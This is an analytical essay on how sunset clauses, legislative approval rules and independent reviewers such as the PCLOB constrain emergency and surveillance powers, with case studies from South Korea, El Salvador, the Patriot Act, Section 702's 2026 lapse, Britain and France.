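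Under a lapse rule, an emergency expires unless the legislature votes to approve it, so a president has no reason to prolong it by preventing legislators from meeting. But 21 or 30 days is a long time to live under military control. A constitution can also let the legislature end an emergency at any time, and keep the lapse rule in case legislators are prevented from meeting.

In July 2025 South Korean legislators tried to make the vote harder to block by changing the martial law statute to bar soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without its speaker's permission. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. A future president will probably give that sentence more weight than the new clause.

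### El Salvador's monthly renewals

El Salvador's constitution has the kind of rule that American reformers want, but the rule has not ended the country's emergency. The government can suspend certain rights for 30 days, and the Legislative Assembly must pass a new decree to extend the suspension. Some suspensions, including those that allow longer detention without a judge, need the votes of three quarters of all members.

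El Salvador's Legislative Assembly declared the emergency on 27 March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days. It has renewed the emergency every month since, more than forty times by early 2026. Police have arrested about 90,000 of the country's roughly six million people, and the government has acknowledged releasing thousands who were innocent. By official figures, the murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to under 2 in 2024. The policy is very popular, and voters re-elected President Nayib Bukele in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote.

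High thresholds could not stop a party with enough seats to meet them. The first decree passed with 67 of 84 votes, four more than the three quarters required. Ackerman's final threshold of 80% would have required 68 votes, so it might have ended the emergency in late 2022 if no additional member could have been persuaded to support renewal. Since the 2024 election, that threshold would have made no difference. The Assembly now has 60 seats, and Bukele's party holds 54 of them, or 90%.

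El Salvador's constitution allows the legislature to extend the emergency only if the circumstances that justified it continue, yet the government boasts that the country is now among the safest in the Americas. The government can answer that the gangs would return if the measures ended, a forecast that a month with little violence cannot refute. Defenders of the emergency can fairly say that a legislature with a huge democratic mandate keeps choosing to extend it, which is how a renewal rule is meant to work. But monthly votes do not help much if nobody has to say what evidence would justify ending the emergency.

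Yoon faced an opposition majority in South Korea's National Assembly, while Bukele has almost no opposition in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly. This explains more of the difference between the two cases than the wording of their constitutions does. A legislative check depends on enough members having something to gain from voting no, and the people who most need that check often have few representatives.

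### Comparisons across countries

In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt, who built the index of emergency constitutions, compared what happened after natural disasters in countries whose constitutions differ in how much the executive can gain from an emergency. Basic human rights suffered more after disasters in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. This supports requiring someone other than the executive to approve the declaration.

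Bjørnskov and Voigt's other main result, which surprised them, was that more people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. If emergency powers worked as intended, fewer people should have died. They think the most likely explanation is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext for gaining power. That is possible, but the result is a correlation, and countries whose constitutions grant generous emergency powers may also have worse roads and hospitals. It is safer to conclude that nobody has shown that broad emergency powers save lives in floods and earthquakes.

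The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to compare how governments respond to the same threat. In *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020), Magnus Lundgren and colleagues studied which states declared an emergency in the first months. Weak democracies that were poorly prepared for a pandemic were considerably more likely to do so than either dictatorships or strong, well-prepared democracies. Governments were also more likely to declare an emergency when many of their neighbours had.

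Dictatorships may have had less need to declare an emergency because they could already do what they wanted. Strong democracies could often rely on health laws that their parliaments had passed years earlier. The influence of neighbouring countries is more worrying if legislative approval is meant to serve as a check, because a legislature that sees emergencies declared all around it may take them as evidence of danger at home, even though some of those declarations may themselves have been copied from other countries.

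## Sunset clauses: the Patriot Act and Section 702

South Africa's constitution ends a declaration of emergency unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause applies the same rule to a statute, so on the set date the government loses the power itself and cannot regain it with a new declaration. Congress put end dates on many of the surveillance powers it granted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For almost two decades it renewed nearly all of those powers or made them permanent. But three expired in March 2020, and in June 2026 Congress let a far more important one lapse. This was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying for foreign intelligence.

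### What an end date changes

If legislators do nothing, a permanent statute stays in force and a temporary one ends. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, treats this default as the only formal difference between the two, but it matters a great deal because passing any law is hard. As with declarations of emergency, opponents of a permanent statute must pass a repeal that can survive a veto, while a temporary one ends unless its supporters win over the House, the Senate and the president. During a debate on import duties in the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an end date the president or a single house could block a repeal.

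An end date also gives legislators time to learn. The US Constitution forbids Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would make legislators reconsider the army regularly in front of the voters, and the opposition would use each vote to draw attention to abuses. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, where a legislature's first judgement is likely to be wrong. If the first judgement is probably right, a permanent law is better, since a second vote takes effort and may end a useful power by accident.

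Legislators who want to narrow a power rather than end it can also use the deadline. Supporters need votes to renew the power before it expires, and they may accept limits to win the vote of a senator who thinks it is useful but too broad. If the power were permanent, that senator would have little to offer in exchange for those limits.

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman 2013) argues that end dates on counterterrorism laws do the opposite of what their advocates intend. Legislators who worry about civil liberties vote for a harsh law because it is temporary. When the date arrives, Congress doesn't seriously reassess the law, partly because legislators misjudged how the world would change and partly because the president dominates counterterrorism policy, so the law becomes permanent.

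Whether this makes sunset clauses harmful depends on two quantities. Suppose a bad provision would pass with probability *a* if it were permanent and with a higher probability *b* if it were temporary, and legislators drop a share *s* of the bad provisions when they expire. The sunset clause leaves fewer bad provisions in the long run only if *b*(1 − *s*) is less than *a*, that is, if

$$s > 1 - \frac{a}{b}$$

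If an end date raises the chance of passage from 50% to 80%, it is worthwhile only if legislators drop more than 37.5% of the bad provisions. If the law would have passed anyway, dropping any of them is an improvement.

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, was close to the second case, at least in the Senate. Senators passed a version without a sunset clause by 96 votes to 1 on 11 October 2001, and the final version, which had one, by 98 to 1 two weeks later. The clause hardly affected the result there, so the drawback that Berman describes was small. It may have been larger in the House, where members were more doubtful and had insisted on the clause.

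### The sixteen temporary sections

The sunset clause covered sixteen sections of the Patriot Act, which would end on 31 December 2005.

| Sections | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 201, 202 | Wiretaps in terrorism and computer-crime cases | Permanent in 2006 |
| 203(b), 203(d) | Sharing of criminal investigators' findings with intelligence agencies | Permanent in 2006 |
| 204, 209, 212, 217, 220 | Access to email, voicemail and other electronic messages | Permanent in 2006 |
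| 207, 214, 218 | Longer and easier surveillance for foreign intelligence | Permanent in 2006 |
| 223, 225 | Lawsuits over leaked information, and immunity for companies that help with wiretaps | Permanent in 2006 |
| 206 | "Roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another | Expired in 2020 |
| 215 | Secret court orders for business records | Expired in 2020 |

The sunset clause would have ended not only surveillance powers but also section 223, a safeguard that let people sue the government for leaking what it had learned about them. The clause did not cover the Act's expansion of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand phone and bank records without a judge's approval, so that expansion was permanent. The FBI was soon making tens of thousands of these requests a year, far more than it ever made under section 215.

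Walker (2003), in *Sunrise, Sunset*, describes an attempt by Republicans under Senator Orrin Hatch to remove the end date for the Patriot Act's temporary sections less than two years after Congress had set it. The delay should have produced evidence about those sections, but according to FindLaw's *The Important But Flawed USA Patriot Act*, published before the deadline, the Justice Department had still not given Congress the comprehensive report on them that it had requested.

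In December 2005, senators who wanted more safeguards blocked the renewal, and Congress passed two short extensions while they negotiated. They won some safeguards in the law of March 2006, which let companies challenge section 215 orders they received in court and required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI used the power. But Congress also made fourteen of the sixteen sections permanent, so critics could no longer use a deadline to force changes to them.

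Congress gave a new end date to the other two and to the "lone wolf" power of 2004, which allowed wiretaps on a foreigner suspected of terrorism who had no known link to a foreign government or group. Daniel Lungren, then a Republican congressman, wrote in *A Congressional Perspective on the Patriot Act Extenders* that all three were "critical". The Justice Department repeatedly told Congress that it had never used the lone-wolf power, and Congress renewed it anyway.

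### Section 215 and its ten end dates

Section 215 had ten end dates in less than twenty years.

| When Congress acted | New end date |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | 31 December 2005 |
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 |
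| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 |
| November 2019 | 15 March 2020 |

Five of the nine extensions lasted three months or less. They kept the power in force while legislators argued, but a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if it is postponed each time it arrives. In May 2011, with the power about to expire, President Obama was at a summit in France and had a machine in Washington sign the extension.

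Secrecy did more harm than haste. In May 2006, two months after the first long renewal, a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, accepted that section 215 allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal oversight board later concluded that it did not. Many legislators who voted on the 2010 and 2011 extensions did not know about the programme, and those who did could not discuss it publicly. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, could only warn that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had interpreted the law.

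Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information. Section 215 is good evidence for this view. Its end date forced Congress to vote without requiring the executive to tell most members what they were voting on. They found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked secret documents to journalists.

The June 2015 deadline therefore worked differently from the earlier ones. The House passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed section 215 but ended bulk collection, by 338–88. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted a renewal without changes. Just Security describes a plan to fill the Senate's schedule until the last moment and then frighten senators into voting for an unchanged renewal. But on 23 May the Senate rejected even a two-month extension, 54–45, and the three powers lapsed at the end of the month. Two days later the Senate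 passed the House bill, 67–32, which restored the powers in narrower form.

Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* credits the end date with forcing Congress to settle a controversy that might otherwise have dragged on. That seems right, although the leaks had already shown legislators what the power meant in practice, and a federal appeals court had ruled in May that section 215 did not permit bulk collection. The bill was also narrow. The Cato Institute pointed out at the time that it did not change Section 702 or surveillance abroad under a presidential order from the 1980s.

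By 2019 the NSA had shut down its remaining phone-records programme, but the Trump administration asked Congress to renew the authority for it permanently. In March 2020 the House passed a renewal with some reforms, 278–136, but the Senate did not approve it before all three powers expired on 15 March. Senators passed their own version in May, 80–16. President Trump, who was angry about FBI surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and House leaders gave up. Congress has not restored the powers.

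The provisions expired because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on the same bill, although nobody in Congress had won a vote to end them. If the statute had been permanent, the same disagreement would have left the provisions in force.

Section 215 has expired, but the Patriot Act's savings clause lets the FBI keep using it in any foreign intelligence investigation that began before the end date, and for any offence committed before then. An investigation of a terrorist group can last for many years, so an expired power of this sort fades slowly, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it is left. Before the 2015 lapse, Wittes thought, in *On the Oddity of the Patriot Act Sunset Provisions*, that agencies relying on this clause would face a growing risk of lawsuits while the power became gradually less useful. For new investigations, the law on records went back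 to its form before 2001, which covered only a few types of business, such as hotels and car-rental companies.

### How Section 702 works

FISA's ordinary procedure requires the government to get a court order for each target and to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 to let agencies skip this step for foreigners who are outside the United States but whose messages pass through American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), it works in three steps:

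1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which sets out procedures for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year.
3. The government then directs phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' messages, without a separate court order for each target.

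Section 702 surveillance had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's side of the conversation too, and the FBI can search it without a warrant. Most of the political argument is about these searches. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

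Section 702 had an end date from the start, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains that each renewal set a new end date and that Congress generally made its changes to the law during renewals. In 2024 Congress wrote into the statute the approval rules for searches of Americans' data that the FBI had already adopted as a renewal approached. The deadline may therefore have improved the FBI's behaviour before Congress voted. The FBI also had other reasons to change, including a series of embarrassing court opinions, and their effects cannot be cleanly separated from the deadline's.

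The 2024 renewal also fits Berman's paradox. House leaders shortened the proposed renewal from five years to two to win over reluctant Republicans. An amendment requiring a warrant then failed on a tied House vote, 212–212. The closer end date therefore probably helped to pass a law without the reform those Republicans wanted. But it also moved the next renewal fight up to April 2026, and the critics won that one.

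### The lapse of June 2026

President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes. In the early hours of 17 April, twenty Republicans stopped the House from voting on one, as The New York Times' *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026) reports. A proposed five-year extension had also failed. Congress passed a ten-day extension instead.

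On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill increased the criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to justify searches about Americans in writing, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). It didn't require a warrant. The Senate would not accept the bill in time, and the next day Congress passed a second stopgap, this one for 45 days. The House approved it by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

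Senators obtained a concession in return for that extension. The surveillance court had issued a secret opinion on 17 March, along with its latest approval of the programme. The two leaders of the Senate intelligence committee agreed to ask the government to declassify the opinion before the next vote, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). A short extension used this way can give legislators the evidence they lack, if the government releases it.

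By early June, negotiators seemed close to a three-year deal with moderate reforms. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats who strongly supported Section 702 refused to renew it with Pulte about to take charge of the intelligence agencies. On 11 June the House rejected an extension by 218 votes to 198. McKinnon (2026), in *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms*, counts 199 Democrats and 19 conservatives among the opponents. Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June, for the first time since 2008.

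The conservatives wanted protection for Americans' messages, while many Democrats objected to the man who would be supervising the programme. Neither group had to persuade the other, since both only had to vote no. It is reasonable to consider who will hold a power before renewing it, though it is a little odd that a dispute over an appointment decided the fate of a surveillance programme. Under a permanent statute, Congress could not have used Section 702 as leverage over the appointment.

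### Why the collection continued

The agencies kept collecting messages under Section 702 after it lapsed. The 2008 law's savings clause keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued in effect until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had approved a one-year certification on 17 March 2026, about a month before the statute was first due to expire. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse.

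Companies have to keep cooperating. They keep their immunity from customers' lawsuits, and the surveillance court can fine a company that refuses. NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) puts the risk at $250,000 a day. The predecessor of Section 702 expired in February 2008, and the court held later that year that directives issued under that law were still binding and that it could still enforce them. A company that refused to obey directives now because the statute has expired would be making a similar argument.

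Supporters of the programme disagreed about how dangerous the lapse was. Roll Call's *Turning down the lights on US surveillance authorities* (2026), by the former attorney general Michael Mukasey and Jamil Jaffer, called it self-sabotage. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that it was clearly not "a horrific risk" but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible. Some lawmakers worried that companies might stop handing over messages while challenging the law in court. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants stronger privacy protections, pointed out that the surveillance court must decide such cases within 30 days, and she did not expect a ruling to take very long.

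The savings clause weakened the sunset clause, since the government lost nothing on the day of the lapse. But it probably also made the lapse possible, because legislators would have been much more afraid to vote no if they had thought collection would stop at midnight. EPIC, a privacy group, told readers on the day of the vote that surveillance would continue (*FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026). The savings clause gave the government nine months of warning instead of a sudden loss, which is long enough to negotiate a new law.

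The Congressional Research Service expects that after 17 March 2027 the government will need an individual order for most of this surveillance. Agencies could prepare applications for only a fraction of their roughly 350,000 targets, and many of those targets would not meet the probable cause test. The expiry would therefore be a large loss if it ever took full effect.

Six days before the lapse, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would be hard to defend for collection inside the United States, because FISA allows most of that collection only under its own procedures. If a court accepted the order anyway, Congress would have gained very little from setting an end date.

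### From June to December 2026

The lapse did not produce a quick deal. On the day of the failed House vote, President Trump had named the prosecutor Jay Clayton as permanent director of national intelligence. According to Sledge (2026), in *Senate Democrats Aren’t Happy About Trump’s Spy Law Ultimatum*, Senate Democrats thought this put them on a "glide path" to renewal until the president paused the nomination. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) reports that he also tied renewal to an unrelated elections bill. By then the president was using the deadline as leverage too. A sunset clause gives bargaining power to anyone who can tolerate the expiry, and the White House could tolerate it because collection was secure until March 2027.

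Senators asked in April for the FISA court's secret opinion so that they could judge the programme before voting. In September the government missed a statutory deadline to declassify it, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026), and it was still unpublished in early December.

In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses, starting in January 2027. Intelligence officials asked the outgoing Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, supports renewal before January because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards. More than 25 civil society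 groups objected that adding it so late would avoid a proper debate. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said that reform had never felt so close. In early December 2026, Section 702 was still expired and Congress had not decided whether to revive it through the defence bill.

Attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill removes most of the advantage that the sunset clause gives opponents. They would have to vote against soldiers' pay to stop Section 702. Congress had used the same method in 2009 and 2019, when it extended Section 215 through spending bills.

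### Temporary laws in Britain and France

A British law meant to be temporary lasted for 26 years. In November 1974 the Irish Republican Army bombed two pubs in Birmingham and killed 21 people. Eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. Its powers would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them until permanent terrorism legislation replaced them in 2001. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the Act, later wrote that he would have been horrified to learn how long it would last.

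Members of Parliament usually voted on an order that they could accept or reject but not amend. Labour opposed renewal for years after it lost power in 1979, but the government had a majority and always won. American critics could at least trade their votes for changes, and they could block a bill in several places.

France let its state of emergency expire but kept milder versions of several emergency powers. The government declared the emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times before it ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, a new law had moved the milder powers into ordinary law, including searches of homes, closures of places of worship and limits on where a suspect may go. The law made improvements, such as requiring a judge's approval for home searches, and included a sunset clause under which these powers would expire at the end of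 2020. Parliament extended that date by seven months and then made the powers permanent in July 2021.

By contrast, most of the temporary powers in the UK Coronavirus Act 2020 ended by their two-year limit. Parliament passed the Act within a week in March 2020 and required a House of Commons vote on the powers every six months. The Commons approved them every time, but ministers dropped some early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. Ministers could have extended them by six months at a time but did so for only a few. The main lockdown rules, however, were made under a 1984 public health statute, which remains in force.

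### When a power really ends

A power with an end date lapses only if someone who can block its renewal is willing to let it lapse. There was someone in that position for section 215 in 2020 and Section 702 in 2026, but never in Britain during the Northern Ireland conflict, because the government controlled the House of Commons. End dates work the same way on any kind of statute, including protective ones. Congress passed a ban on some assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and Gersen notes that it lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent.

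People give up a power more readily when nobody depends on it any longer. Britain's pandemic powers were of little use after the pandemic, and no agency had organised its permanent work around them. The American government, by contrast, attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to Section 702. Section 702 will therefore likely be restored in some form, and the dispute is mainly about whether the new version will require a warrant.

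Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that an end date would almost certainly have led to a narrower version of the 2001 law authorising force against those behind the September attacks. Presidents have since used that law against groups that did not exist in 2001. "Almost certainly" is too strong, because Congress repeatedly extended section 215 without narrowing it. Congress changed that power substantially at renewal only after legislators and the public had learned how the government was using it. Legislators also need to be able to vote on the power alone and amend it. Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, found something similar in American states, where sunset laws worked best if the threat of expiry was credible and legislators had to choose renewal actively. Those laws mostly concern agencies and regulations, and letting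 these lapse is less frightening than letting a security power lapse, so the threat is probably more credible there.

Drafters can address most of these conditions. A statute can require the executive to publish a report on its use of a power several months before the end date. It can also make a short extension the automatic penalty for a late report, which gives officials who want a long renewal a reason to publish on time. The statute can cover every power that officials could use as a substitute, and it can put an end date on its savings clause. Section 702's savings clause allows collection to continue for at most a year, while the Patriot Act's still has no end date, more than six years after the underlying powers expired.

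## Independent reviewers with access to secrets

Officials who report on their own powers have a reason to find that the powers work. If the evidence is secret, legislators cannot check it and may have to vote on renewal with only the executive's account. In June 2013, two weeks after Edward Snowden's leaks began, President Obama said that NSA surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats", according to Jefferson Public Radio (2014). Most members of Congress could not check whether this was true.

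An independent reviewer is a person or board outside the agencies that has access to secret material and reports on how officials use a power. An American board examined the phone-records part of Obama's claim and found very little evidence for it, which helped to end that programme. In 2025 President Trump removed most of the board's members. Since the 1980s Britain has relied mainly on a single reviewer who, like the American board, can't stop the government from acting.

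### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs a security clearance and access to documents. Briefings are not enough, because the officials who give them choose what to leave out. Internal papers written before a controversy began are better evidence, because the people who wrote them were not trying to persuade a critic.

The reviewer also has to be able to publish. Some facts must stay secret, but if an agency can edit the conclusions too, the public learns only what the agency would have said anyway. And the reviewer needs secure tenure, because someone whom the president can dismiss, or who hopes a minister will renew the appointment, has a reason to soften criticism.

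Reviewers usually have no power to cancel an order or end a programme. One argument for this limit is that a reviewer who approved operations would share responsibility for them and might later want to defend them. But it also means that a legislature, a court or the executive itself has to act on what the reviewer finds.

### An American board with empty seats

In July 2004, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended a board to watch over civil liberties. A month later President George W. Bush created one, whose 22 members represented parts of the government, including the Justice and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies. It met six times. Congress then set up a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board inside the president's office, and in 2007 made it an independent agency. The new board had five members with staggered six-year terms. The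 president nominated them, the Senate had to confirm them, and no more than three could belong to the same party.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members for more than four years. In that time Congress extended section 215, the legal basis for the phone-records programme, four times. The vacancy ended in August 2012, when the Senate confirmed four members. The chairman, David Medine, took office on 29 May 2013, a week before the first story based on Edward Snowden's leaks.

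Even a working board might have missed the NSA's phone records programme. The four early members had chosen Section 702 as a priority before the leaks. They began studying phone records only after thirteen senators asked for an investigation, a week after newspapers had revealed the programme.

### Testing twelve success stories

The NSA was collecting the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts could start a search only from a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. They could then retrieve that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that second group. If each number had 75 contacts, a single search would reach 75 numbers in the first round, 5,625 in the second and more than 400,000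 in the third.

To defend this programme and Section 702, the intelligence agencies had compiled 54 cases in which one or the other "contributed to a success story". Only twelve involved the phone records. PCLOB examined all twelve, with access to classified files, for its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board asked what the records had added to each investigation, and whether investigators could have learned the same thing by asking a phone company about a particular suspect. It then sorted the cases by the kind of help the records had given, counting some cases more than once.

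| Kind of help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
| Sorting urgent leads quickly | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

Officials most often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, whom someone in the United States had asked for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York. He gave up the plan after an acquaintance told him the authorities were asking about him. The phone records' only concrete contribution was a new number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

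The strongest evidence for the programme was the case of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI about an indirect link between a number in Somalia and one in San Diego, which turned out to be Moalin's. The FBI reopened an old investigation of him, and he and three others were convicted of sending money to the armed group al-Shabaab. None was accused of planning an attack. PCLOB thought the FBI might have found Moalin anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court read the classified record and upheld the convictions, but it said that if officials had given the impression that the phone records played a larger role, that impression was inconsistent with the record.

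The board could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It found no deliberate abuse, but concluded by three votes to two that section 215 did not authorise the programme, and recommended that the government end it.

This negative result is more convincing because the agencies picked the cases themselves. They had a strong incentive to offer their best examples, so if those showed little, the rest probably showed less. A favourable finding from cases an agency chose would deserve more suspicion.

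Some changes came before the board published its report. The board sent the White House near-final conclusions on 3 January 2014 and met the president five days later. On 17 January Obama cut the three rounds of searching to two, as the board had recommended, and said that a court should approve the starting numbers. Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015. The board was only partly responsible, since a separate group of presidential advisers had also criticised the programme and two courts had ruled against it. But it had given legislators a detailed answer to the claim that ending the programme would lead to deaths.

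The board did something similar in February 2020, shortly before section 215 expired in March. It reported that the narrower programme Congress had allowed in 2015 had cost about $100 million over four years. The programme had twice given the FBI information that the bureau did not already have, and one of those cases led to an investigation. Congress let the power lapse for other reasons, so the report probably changed few votes. Still, legislators could now compare a programme's cost with its results, which they could not do in 2011.

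### A kinder verdict on Section 702

PCLOB's separate report on Section 702, published in July 2014 after another public hearing, was much more favourable. The board considered the core of the programme lawful and valuable. Section 702 had provided the first lead to previously unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty of the cases the board reviewed, and had helped an existing investigation in about twenty more. The board recommended tighter rules, partly because it was worried about searches for Americans' messages, but did not ask the government to end the programme.

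The same five people reached opposite conclusions about two programmes within six months, so it is hard to dismiss either report as the product of a fixed bias for or against the agencies.

However, a good report doesn't settle a political argument. In September 2023 a three-to-two majority of the board recommended that each search for Americans' messages require the surveillance court's approval. The House still rejected a warrant requirement in April 2024.

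### How the board lost its quorum

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, the board's three Democratic members were told to resign. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails giving them two days to resign. They refused, and the White House dismissed them. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained on a board that needs three members for a quorum.

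LeBlanc and Felten sued. Their *Complaint* (2025) argued that members who feared dismissal for criticising the executive could not give Congress candid advice. The statute does not expressly bar the president from dismissing members, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten, reasoning from the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts. The judge wrote that a free power of dismissal would make members "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The Justice Department replied on appeal that Congress would not have created protection from dismissal "through inferences", in a brief quoted in MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

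The D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling in July 2025. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president on 29 June 2026, overturning a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of independent agencies from being fired. On the same day it did not let the president fire a member of the Federal Reserve's board, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

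The ruling may not decide the privacy board's case. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* summarises it as holding that Congress may not protect members of agencies "that exercise executive power". The Federal Trade Commission enforces laws against companies, while the privacy board investigates, advises and publishes. Its members' best argument for keeping their jobs is therefore that the board cannot stop anything, though this is usually its main weakness. They would still have to overcome the statute's silence. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to rule for them.

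Even if LeBlanc and Felten win, the board might not regain its quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, but Felten's ended in January 2025, and the law lets members stay for at most a year after their terms end. The board would then have only LeBlanc and Williams, and the president would have to nominate a third member to restore the quorum.

Congress could avoid part of this problem by placing a reviewer in its own branch. The Government Accountability Office audits the executive for Congress, and its head serves a fifteen-year term that the president cannot cut short. But the intelligence agencies have long resisted the office's auditors, so Congress would also have to guarantee the reviewer access to secrets.

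### A board of one

The board still publishes under a policy it adopted in October 2024, while it had a quorum. The policy lets its staff issue reports as long as one member remains. Williams says that the staff can continue projects the full board had opened, and that she must approve publication.

In April 2026, the month Section 702 was due to expire, the staff issued a report that largely praised it. They wrote that recent reforms had improved compliance, and warned that the FBI's reluctance to search for Americans' messages might cause it to miss threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who called the report "a BethCLOB report". Williams also published an article urging Congress to renew the law.

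The staff may have been right about Section 702, which the full board had also found valuable in 2014. But readers can no longer infer much from the agreement, because nobody on the board in 2026 was in a position to dissent. In 2014, members from both parties had seen the evidence, and those who disagreed could publish their reasons.

The smaller board has not approved of everything. PCLOB's *Events and Press* describes a later staff report that concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity" and does little to guide how it uses its resources. This criticism concerns how well the FBI does its job and doesn't suggest that the FBI has too much power.

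### Britain's single reviewer

The British post grew out of the temporary 1974 terrorism law. From 1984 ministers appointed an outsider to report each year on how officials were using the law, so that Parliament would have more than the government's word when it voted on renewal. A 2006 statute now requires an annual review of the main terrorism legislation. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is usually a senior barrister who works part-time, has a high security clearance, and can talk to police, intelligence officers and detainees.

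Formally, the reviewer is less independent than an American board member. The home secretary, whose powers are under review, appoints the reviewer, usually for a renewable three-year term. The statute gives the reviewer no power to demand documents, but it does require the home secretary to put the reviewer's report before Parliament, which makes an embarrassing report hard to suppress.

A single reviewer can't lose a quorum or split along party lines, and everyone knows whose judgement the report contains. But the quality of the work depends heavily on one person, and a government can weaken the system by being slow to appoint a successor. The post of Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation in the UK was empty for about seven months before Jonathan Hall took it in May 2019.

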